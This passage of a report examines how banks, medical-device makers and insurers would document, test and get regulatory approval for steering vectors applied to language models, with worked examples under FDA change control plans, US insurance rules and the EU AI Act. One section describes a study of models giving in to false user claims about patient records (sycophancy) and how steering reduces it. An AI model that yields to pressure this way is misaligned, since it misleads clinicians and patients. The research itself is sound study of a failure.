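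The number format used for a model's calculations can also change its outputs. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in two common 16-bit formats on identical hardware and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect outputs, and that 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation. However, 32-bit arithmetic needs more memory and time, and a customer of a closed model can't choose it.

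### Output drift in financial tasks

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three financial tasks at temperature zero, running each model 16 times on each task. The table gives the share of outputs that were identical, character for character.

| Model | Questions about banks' annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
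| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite. They conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because they tested only five models, which also differ in design and in the software that ran them. A model that gave 16 identical outputs could still have a true rate of identical outputs as low as about 81%. Exact matching is also a strict test, because a changed comma counts as much as a changed figure.

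A model's decisions can vary between runs as well as its wording, and this matters more. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave models invented alerts about suspicious transactions to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision in all eight runs on every one of 50 alerts, and GPT-OSS-20B did so on 86% of them. Gemini Flash was run only three times per alert, and made the same decision each time on 68% of them. More runs would probably have lowered that figure, because each run is another chance to disagree. For example, if a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the same alternative the rest of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in 43%.

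A validator who tests a steering vector must therefore first measure the drift between identical runs. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 loan files twice without steering and 30 decisions change. If 50 change when the bank turns the vector on, drift could account for more than half of them. The bank can reduce the problem by comparing decision margins instead of written answers and by keeping the batch size fixed.

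### What a firm needs to replay one decision

If an applicant complains in 2028 about a loan that a steered model refused in 2026, the bank needs the exact version of every item below to rerun the decision.

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the files, with a checksum that reveals any alteration |
| Vector | The numbers themselves, and the examples that produced them |
| Layer | Its number, and the point in the layer where the code adds the vector |
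| Token positions | Every token, the last one only, or the rule that decides |
| Coefficient | Its value, and how the engineer scaled the vector |
| Prompt | The full text, including hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights and of the arithmetic |
| Serving software | Its version and settings, the processors, and the batch size |

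The choice of which tokens to steer is easy to overlook but can greatly affect a model's performance. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, a model's score on a general knowledge test stayed flat at every steering coefficient. When they steered all the tokens, the score fell from 80% to 36%.

The record also has to contain the settings that the software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's experiment, the logs for Anthropic's Claude models listed a temperature of zero, but the software had omitted the temperature from its requests, so the models ran at the default. An auditor who trusted those logs would have replayed the decisions at the wrong temperature.

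Storage is a small obstacle. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes. The bank needs to store each version of the vector and weights only once if every decision's log entry identifies the versions used.

Those links are as important as the files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model the records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies, and asked it to find the evidence behind each result. The model found all the evidence when the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, and all 44 runs could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43% of the evidence and none of the runs could be replayed.

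## Medical devices: the FDA's plan for pre-approved changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies may sell them. If a maker later plans a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, it normally has to apply again. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan could probably cover raising a steering coefficient from one fixed value to another. No maker appears to have tried this, and by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

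### When software is a medical device

Software is a device under federal law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from this definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support a clinician's decision rather than make it. It must also let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

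Software for patients and caregivers is generally still a device, according to the training provider CITI Program. The FDA's current guidance on the four conditions dates from 6 January 2026 and is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. A language model therefore has to meet the same conditions as any other software.

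A program that summarises a patient's notes could therefore be a device or not. If it links every statement to the original note and leaves decisions to the doctor, it may not be one. If its maker sells it to emergency departments so that doctors can prescribe from the summary without opening the notes, it fails the fourth condition. Steering the model to make fewer unsupported statements wouldn't change that, because the doctor still couldn't check where each statement came from.

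### When a change needs a new submission

Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule is stricter for the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval. Any change to them that affects safety or effectiveness needs a submission unless an exception applies. Makers only have to document smaller changes in their own quality records, though makers of the highest-risk devices also report them to the FDA periodically.

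As in banking, whether a steering edit requires a new submission depends on more than its size. If tests showed no difference in the output, the maker would probably only have to record a coefficient change from 4 to 4.01 in its own files. It would probably have to file a new submission to raise the coefficient from 4 to 6 to change what doctors read about allergies and medicines, unless an approved plan covered the change.

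### The predetermined change control plan

Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022 as section 515C, which covers devices of every kind, according to an FDA webinar. The agency's advice for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts. The EU AI Act similarly allows changes determined in advance.

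The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also specifies whether the change will be automatic, how often it will happen, and whether it will be the same at every hospital. The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, any retraining, the tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the way updates reach users. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

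In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include improving performance, accepting data from new equipment, and some adjustments for particular groups of patients. The device must keep its intended use. Changes to its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, are rarely suitable. The agency gives hypothetical examples:

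| Device | Change that a plan could cover | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set specification | A version for patients to use themselves |
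| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The manufacturer has to follow the protocol as well as describe the change. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself will generally need a new submission too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition also explains when changes still need a new submission.

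### Coefficients, vectors and ranges

The guidance doesn't discuss steering. In it, the FDA asks makers which parts of a device they will modify, and gives "only a certain set of coefficients" as one example. These are probably the model's weights, since the question appears under retraining. The next question is more relevant to steering. The FDA asks whether each change needs retraining, so it evidently expects that some won't.

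A new coefficient on an existing vector is the easiest change to describe. If the maker instead rebuilds the vector from more notes, using the same method and for the same purpose, the change resembles the retraining in the FDA's examples, and a plan could probably cover it. A vector that makes the summariser recommend treatments would add a new function, as detecting collapsed lungs does in the feeding-tube example, so it would need a new submission.

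A plan could also cover a range of coefficients, and the FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates. But testing coefficients of 4 and 6 wouldn't prove that 5 is safe. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, the model gave disclaimers less often whether a feature was turned up or down, so the feature's effect was not linear. It would be safer to name a few values and test each one fully before using it. If hospitals could choose their own values, the plan would also have to explain what local conditions justify the differences.

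### What the FDA has said about generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. That month *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of a product derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The product detects and locates abnormalities on X-rays but does not write reports.

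Several products that draft radiology reports have breakthrough designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the FDA during development but doesn't allow it to sell the product. Aidoc received the designation in June for a tool that would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). A company announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reported another in November. The FDA also runs a pilot that exempts some products, including a voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, from premarket authorisation while they collect data. The FDA does not appear to have authorised a generative device since September.

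On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper's approach would rate risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also compares testing a device to training a doctor, with the device first taking standard tests and then showing its abilities on clinical cases, perhaps by running alongside normal care without influencing it. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz thinks change control plans could help with devices that keep changing. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

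The paper also covers devices built on another company's model. The model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA, which might include any steering it applies. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this filing wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the device's maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring might have to cover the underlying model as well. This matters for a steered device because a plan to change the coefficient on one version of a model wouldn't cover the vendor replacing that version.

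### A steering experiment on medical records

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) appear to have run the most detailed medical test of steering so far, in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*. They wanted to stop two small Google models from accepting false claims about a patient's record. In one training pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet and a user asks about naproxen. One answer says the record doesn't mention naproxen, and the other wrongly confirms a naproxen allergy.

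The researchers built one set of vectors against unsupported claims and another against giving in to pressure. They added these to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Probes read the user's latest message and acted as gates, so the model received little or no steering on ordinary questions. The edit to each head is

h' = h + α s ρ σ v

where α and v are the usual coefficient and direction, and s is the gate's reading, from 0 to 1. The term ρ fades the push after the first few tokens, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies. With the gate fully open, a coefficient of 6 therefore starts by pushing a head six times its normal variation, which is hardly a small edit.

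The test used 200 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, with substitutes filled in for the details removed to hide patients' identities. For each record and each of three kinds of false claim or pressure, a user challenged the model four times, more insistently each time. In the last challenge, the user claimed that a doctor had confirmed the false fact.

| Result | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
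|---|---|---|
| Steered model held out longer than unsteered | 551 of 600 | 487 of 600 |
| Steered model gave in sooner | 12 of 600 | 48 of 600 |
| Steered model rejected correct information when asked to fix a mistake | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Separation of the two controls in the model's output (out of 100) | 79 | 50 |

These are large improvements, but a model that holds out longer may still give in before the end. The last row also shows that in Gemma, steering against one fault often affected the other.

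Tripathi and colleagues did not measure clinical accuracy directly. On 625 ordinary questions per model, the steered and unsteered answers were almost identical, with a similarity score of about 0.997 out of 1. But most of these answers received hardly any steering, because the gate for unsupported claims opened on only about 4% of ordinary questions and the gate for pressure on about 2%. Similarity is also a poor test of medical facts, because an answer that changes a blood result from 4.2 to 6.2 can still score high. Another language model judged most answers. Three experts in healthcare AI compared 18 pairs of answers and agreed on every choice, but the pairs came from only three records.

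The experiment ran on a single local computer, with no patients and no live deployment. It also did not compare steering with a stronger prompt. The prompt it used told the models only to be helpful and use the record, and did not tell them to trust the record over the user. In a smaller test with ten records, some larger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, resisted every challenge without steering. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which tries to stop irrelevant details from influencing clinical classifications, does compare steering with three kinds of prompt. But it chose the settings for two rival steering methods on its test data, which probably makes those methods look better than they are. The FDA wants device makers to keep test data separate from development.

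The results also don't transfer directly to a summariser. The gate for unsupported claims checks the user's message for a false claim, but a doctor who asks for a summary makes no claim. The maker would need a different gate or have to steer every summary.

### A plan for moving the coefficient from 4 to 6

Suppose a company makes the emergency department summariser described above. All the figures in this example are invented. The summariser runs on an open-weight model, which the company steers against unsupported statements in every summary, with a coefficient of 4. In the company's tests, 6% of summaries contained a statement unsupported by the notes, and 4% left out something important, such as an allergy. The company hopes that raising the coefficient to 6 will reduce the share of summaries with unsupported statements. Because the FDA authorises a plan only as part of a device, the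 company submits the following plan along with the device.

**Description of modifications.** To reduce unsupported statements, the company will raise the coefficient from 4 to 6 once, manually, at every hospital. It will not change the weights, vector, layer, token positions, prompt or intended use. The software will reject any value other than 4 or 6.

**Modification protocol.** The company will collect notes for 4,000 patients from six hospitals that supplied no data for building the vector or choosing its coefficient. Staff outside the engineering team will keep these notes. There will be no retraining. The device will summarise each patient's notes at both settings, and two doctors who don't know the setting will check each summary against the notes. A third will settle disagreements. The new setting must pass every test:

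| Test | Pass mark at coefficient 6 |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Fewer than at 4, with the whole 95% confidence interval below zero |
| Important omissions | An increase of less than 1 percentage point at the top of the 95% confidence interval |
| Patient groups by age, sex and race | No rise in omissions above 2 points in any group of at least 500 patients |
| Notes in which a later entry corrects an earlier one | The summary uses the correction in at least 490 of 500 extra cases |
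| Discharge letters written by the same model | The letters still pass their original tests |

If any test fails, the company will record the failure and keep the coefficient at 4. If all pass, it will update the labelling, tell the hospitals, and log the coefficient and the other items needed to replay each summary.

After the change, doctors will check 200 summaries a week. If at least 45 of the latest 800 summaries have important omissions, or if the company links a serious injury to the change, it will return the setting to 4 within an hour. It will then produce new summaries for patients still in hospital. If the true omission rate were 4%, the check would trigger a rollback by chance in fewer than 2% of four-week periods. If the rate rose to 6%, it would trigger one in about 70% of those periods.

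**Impact assessment.** The expected benefit is that fewer doctors will act on false statements. The main risk is that the model will also leave out true statements with little support in the notes, such as a reaction that only one nurse recorded. It may also keep using an earlier entry after someone has corrected it, or work less well for some groups of patients. The protocol includes a test for each risk. The plan contains only one change, so there are no combinations of changes to assess. Discharge letters have their own test because they use the same steered model.

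Now suppose the company runs the tests. Unsupported statements fall from 240 summaries to 140, an easy pass. Important omissions rise from 160 to 188, because 84 summaries gain one and 56 lose one. The increase is 28 / 4,000, or 0.7 points, and its standard error is

√(84 + 56 − 28² / 4,000) / 4,000 ≈ 0.30 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. Since 1.3 is above the limit, the company has to keep the coefficient at 4. It may think that 100 fewer summaries with false statements justify 28 more with omissions, and it could be right, but it would have to argue that in a new submission. It also can't keep repeating the test until it passes, because the FDA allows a retest only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

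Testing the new coefficient properly takes about 2,700 hours of doctors' time, if they check each of 8,000 summaries twice and spend ten minutes on each check. Halving the number of patients would halve that time, but a setting with no real effect on omissions would then pass the omissions test only about two times in three, compared with nine in ten with the full number of patients.

### Is a small edit safe enough for a plan?

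Steering fits this kind of plan well in some ways. The FDA's examples include retraining, which can alter every weight in a model, whereas the summariser's plan changes one number and can restore the old one immediately. Some of that advantage disappears if a maker builds the effect into the weights. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this for general question answering. It cut unsupported answers by about 30% to 40% without any intervention during use, but undoing it means restoring the earlier weights.

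One objection is that limiting the coefficient doesn't limit the effects. In an experiment described earlier, turning down one Gemma feature made the model speak as "we" in every answer. A plan can set pass marks only for problems that its writers foresee, so a summariser that began to write "we examined the patient" could pass all the tests above.

Tripathi and colleagues used the models' activations to partly distinguish sequences that steering harmed from those it helped (AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.72). They suggest that steering shifts neighbouring behaviours, such as speculation and overclaiming. But they took these measurements on the unsteered models, so the result is better evidence that some prompts are risky to steer than that steering causes those shifts. A device maker could use the activations to find difficult cases for its test set.

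Retraining can also have unforeseen effects, but the FDA still allows it in plans, relying on tests of the whole device and monitoring after release. The same approach seems reasonable for one vector and one or two named coefficients. It is much harder to justify for a wide range of coefficients or for new vectors with new purposes, because results from testing one edit are little help in predicting the effects of the next.

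The ease of steering also creates a legal risk. An engineer who sets the live summariser's steering coefficient to 7 for an afternoon to satisfy one hospital has departed from the authorised plan, even if every summary improves. Engineers can change a coefficient before the compliance department knows, whereas retraining a model takes long enough for someone to object. The software should therefore reject values outside the plan.

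## Insurance: state bulletins, examination questions and discrimination tests

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts rules that each state can adopt. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a bulletin that sets principles for AI governance, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023) explains. Unlike the US bank guidance on model risk, the bulletin covers generative AI, so it applies to a steered language model.

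According to the NAIC, the bulletin calls for an insurer to keep a written programme for governing its AI, with stronger controls where the risk is greater. The programme includes testing models and overseeing vendors. During an examination, the state can ask for the programme and for documents about a particular model, such as its test results. Decisions made with AI still have to comply with existing insurance law, including the rules against unfair trade practices.

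*NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* gives 24 states, possibly because it counts Washington, D.C. as a state.

### What examiners ask

The NAIC has drafted the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions to help examiners apply the bulletin. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, some in planned examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that the supplement is not a certification scheme or a new law.

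Insurers' answers are confidential, so the public results of the pilot are mostly changes to the form. In version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) presented on 31 August, regulators ask for a list of models, count generative and agentic models separately, and add questions about explainability and vendors' models. They planned to consider a later version for adoption in November, so the final wording may differ.

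An examiner can stop after the first part if an insurer uses little AI. The later parts contain several questions about high-risk models that would apply to steering.

| Wording in version 5.0 | What it means for a steered model |
|---|---|
| "AI model name and version number" | One version can make different decisions with different steering settings |
| "Is the Company able to modify the AI model as necessary?" | With an open-weight model, yes; with a closed one, only the vendor can steer |
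| "guardrails to manage model related risk" | A vector that prevents a particular failure fits here, along with how often it fails |
| "Last date of model testing" | A test from before the latest steering change covers a different system |
| How the insurer "ensures explainability and transparency" | Probe and ablation results could help, if the insurer has checked their labels |
| Use of data on "Age, Gender, Ethnicity/Race" in development | Labelled examples used to build a race vector probably count |

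Regulators also ask insurers to rate each model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. If a steering vector is a control, the insurer has to rate the model without it, so the vector can lower the rating only if it counts as part of the model. Insurers therefore have an incentive to classify it that way, and an examiner would be wise to ask for results with the steering off as well.

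Many firms may find written evidence harder to produce. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August that the most consistent answer he hears about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears it mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He also warned that a firm can keep the same model but materially change its risk by changing what surrounds it, such as its tools or permissions. Steering can also materially change the risk while the firm keeps the same model.

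### New York and Colorado

New York's rules don't follow the NAIC bulletin, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*. The state's July 2024 letter covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a three-step assessment that insurers must document. The insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must then search for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet its business needs.

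Steering could be such a method. If an insurer can use steering to greatly reduce a gap with little loss of accuracy, it will struggle to justify leaving the model unchanged. But it would first need evidence that the steering works on its own applicants.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to "any insurance practice", which includes claims, but only for individual life insurance, private car insurance and health plans. It covers only insurers that use external consumer data or models that rely on it. The Casualty Actuarial Society lists credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (records of how someone drives) as examples of such data. A claims model that reads only the claimant's letter and the insurer's own files may therefore fall outside the regulation.

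Colorado extended its AI governance regulation from life insurance to car and health insurance in October 2025. Since 1 July 2026, car and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Health insurers must also involve a person in coverage decisions, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

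The regulation also requires insurers to describe in their annual reports how they test for unfair discrimination, but Colorado hasn't adopted the rules that would specify the tests. Life insurers asked what to do about this before their December 2024 reports, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. The state has since told insurers in all three lines that they can omit the description until it adopts those rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

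California has sent insurers a survey on AI, due on 30 December, and will use the answers to decide whether it needs further safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### How a discrimination test works

Insurers usually don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and updates it using the neighbourhood:

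P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with the claimant's surname are Black and 40% are White. Suppose also that 0.3% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its White residents live in the claimant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.003 = 0.0018 for Black and 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 for White. The probability that the claimant is Black is therefore 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0004), or 82%.

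The insurer then compares outcomes. It counts this person as 0.82 of a Black claimant and 0.18 of a White one, and calculates each group's rate as

rate = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to the group, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome was favourable and 0 if not. These estimates can hide part of a gap. If a model treats Black claimants worse than White claimants who have the same surname and neighbourhood, the test can't tell them apart, because it gives them all the same probability.

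Finally, the insurer divides each group's rate by the rate for White claimants and compares the ratio with a threshold. US employers have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb in hiring. The NAIC's draft has no threshold, so an insurer has to choose one and defend it. The insurer also needs to check whether the gap could be due to chance, especially when a group is small.

### A claims model that fails

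In this example, which uses invented figures, a car insurer uses an open-weight language model to read drivers' accounts of minor accidents. The model either approves a claim for immediate payment or sends it to an adjuster, which can delay payment by weeks. The insurer removes names and addresses from the text, then tests the model on 10,000 old claims that adjusters had checked in full, chosen so that each group has a similar mix of accidents and repair costs. The insurer uses a threshold of 0.80.

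| Inferred group | Claims | Paid at once, unsteered | Ratio | Paid at once, steered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 70% | | 68% | |
| Black | 2,000 | 54% | 0.77 | 64% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 1,500 | 63% | 0.90 | 57% | 0.84 |
| Asian | 500 | 69% | 0.99 | 67% | 0.99 |

The unsteered model fails because the ratio for Black claimants is 0.77. A gap of 16 percentage points between groups this large is far too big to be chance. Since the model never saw the names, it is probably reacting to something in how people write or what they mention.

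An engineer first tells the model to ignore any sign of the claimant's background, but the ratio rises only to 0.79. She then builds a race direction from a separate set of claims, using accounts by people whose inferred probability of being Black or White is at least 90%. She applies the midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used in their work on hiring. The ratio rises to 0.94 and the model passes. The number of claims paid immediately falls only slightly, from 6,570 to 6,550.

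The insurer could then answer the NAIC's questions with:

- the model's version, together with the direction, layer and midpoint of the edit
- both sets of results in the table, and the date of each test
- results for the written instruction and for random directions
- the examples used to build the direction, with a note that their racial labels are estimates.

The note about racial labels could prompt the legal objection to corrections built from protected characteristics, but without it the insurer's answer about the data used in development would be incomplete.

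### What the pass leaves open

An examiner could start by checking the model's accuracy. Adjusters had found 1,900 of the Black claimants' claims valid and 100 invalid. Before steering, the model immediately paid 1,065 of the valid claims and 15 of the invalid ones. After steering, it immediately paid 1,250 and 30. Prompt payment therefore reaches 185 more valid claims, but the share of invalid claims the model stops in this group falls from 85% to 70%. For White claimants, that share is 80% both before and after steering.

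The 10-point difference could be due to chance, because it rests on only 100 invalid claims from Black claimants. The insurer should check more such claims before deciding whether the edit has damaged the model's ability to spot bad ones. It should also report how often the model pays valid claims at once, which matters more to honest customers than the overall rate. That figure has risen from 56% to 66% for Black claimants and fallen from 73% to 71% for White claimants.

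The edit also left Hispanic claimants worse off. The model pays 90 fewer of them immediately, and their ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84. The new ratio still passes, so a report that listed only passes and failures would not show the drop. The engineer built the direction from Black and White claimants' accounts, and it may also contain something about how people write in a second language. She could add a second direction for Hispanic claimants, but she would have to test the two together.

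Because the engineer inferred customers' race partly from neighbourhood, her direction may represent neighbourhood rather than race. The test relies on the same estimates, so it could show a large improvement even if the edit did little about race. The insurer could check this by repeating the test on customers who have volunteered their race.

The passing result may also not last. Suppose a hailstorm brings in 3,000 claims, many of them written by repair shops. The steered model approves immediate payment for 60% of White claimants and 47% of Black claimants, a ratio of 0.78, so it fails the test again. The engineer built the edit from drivers' accounts of collisions, and it may not work as well on repair shops' descriptions of hail damage.

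Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with ways to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026). After the hailstorm, switching off the edit would only bring back the model that failed the first test, so the insurer could send all hail claims to adjusters until it has a better correction. Imsirovic similarly said at the NAIC meeting that a dashboard that never leads to changes is weak evidence of control.

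### Expected losses and the limits of the lending evidence

Most of the evidence for correcting racial gaps by editing activations comes from experiments on hiring and university admissions, since the Bank of England's mortgage experiment didn't try to correct a gap. None of these experiments used insurance data, so insurers can use their methods but can't tell from the results how well those methods will work in insurance.

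The evidence applies best to decisions like the one in the example, where a model reads free text and chooses between two outcomes. A valid claim is payable whatever group the customer belongs to, so the insurer can check the model against the adjusters' findings.

Insurers may charge people different prices if their expected costs differ. State laws generally prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which traditionally means charging different prices for the same risk. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers cost an average of $900 and $1,000 a year in claims, and the insurer charges them $1,080 and $1,200. Both groups pay 1.2 times their expected cost. If an engineer steered the pricing model until everyone paid $1,140, the first group would pay 1.27 times its expected cost and the second 1.14 times, so the equal prices would be harder to justify actuarially.

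If the insurer had been charging the second group $1,300, or 1.3 times its cost, a correction to $1,200 would be easy to defend. An insurer therefore has to compare prices with expected losses before it steers, and the hiring experiments do not show how to do this. Steering has no role in many pricing models, because insurers often use generalised linear models, in which an actuary can read and change the weight on each factor directly.

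Language models can still affect prices indirectly. Imsirovic said that underwriters usually use AI to turn unstructured documents into structured data. Suppose a model reads inspection reports and records whether each house has had water damage, and a conventional formula then sets the premium. If the model wrongly records damage more often for one group's houses, that group will pay too much even though the formula is actuarially sound. The insurer can find such errors by comparing the model's entries with the original reports, group by group. Trying steering on these entries would be more promising than trying it on the price itself, because the report shows the correct entry.

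## The EU AI Act: documentation and substantial modification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in lending, insurance and medicine. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires a new assessment when a firm substantially modifies one. The Act doesn't mention steering, and its definition of substantial modification doesn't refer to the size of the edit, so whether a steering vector counts probably depends on how it affects the system's results.

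### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The creditworthiness entry does not cover fraud detection. Under a separate rule, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

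| System | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Model that approves or refuses mortgages for individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that prices life or health insurance for individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency department summariser sold as a medical device | Yes, if an outside body must assess it | 2 August 2028 |
| Assistant that refers difficult mortgage questions to an adviser | Probably not, unless it assesses the customer's creditworthiness | |
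| Barclays analysts' classifier of sentences about companies | No, because it doesn't rate individuals | |
| Model that sorts car insurance claims | Not under the insurance entry | |

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the original Act's dates with these later ones, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the European Union on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

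Most of the official standards that support the Act haven't been published yet. A firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A firm therefore can't yet rely on an official standard for testing or logging a steered model.

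Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For example, a vendor that starts selling a credit model in 2026 and adds a steering vector in 2028 must bring the whole system into compliance if the vector is a significant design change. That could take months, even if adding the vector took an afternoon. In the Omnibus's introductory recitals, lawmakers write both that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" and that a "significant change" ends it, so it is unclear whether a small edit would end the exemption.

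### The duties that steering touches

The provider, usually the firm that develops the system, must write technical documentation before selling or using the system, then keep that documentation up to date and store it for ten years. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's general logic, its main design choices and assumptions, dated and signed test reports, and any changes over the system's life. The provider must also explain how it used or modified pre-trained models from other companies. A vendor that builds a credit scorer by steering an open-weight model would have to describe the steering vector in this documentation.

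Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and the provider should measure it with the steering on.

Under Article 12, the system must automatically log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. A change to the steering coefficient is an obvious candidate for logging. But firms need to keep these logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. If a customer complained about a refused loan a year later, a bank that kept its logs for only the minimum period would still have a description of every setting, but might have no record of which one was in use when it refused the loan.

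Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Setting the steering coefficient to zero may not leave the system in a safe state, because the original fault returns. A probe's reading could help a loan officer interpret a score, but a misleading label on the probe could make the officer trust the model too much, a danger the article specifically mentions.

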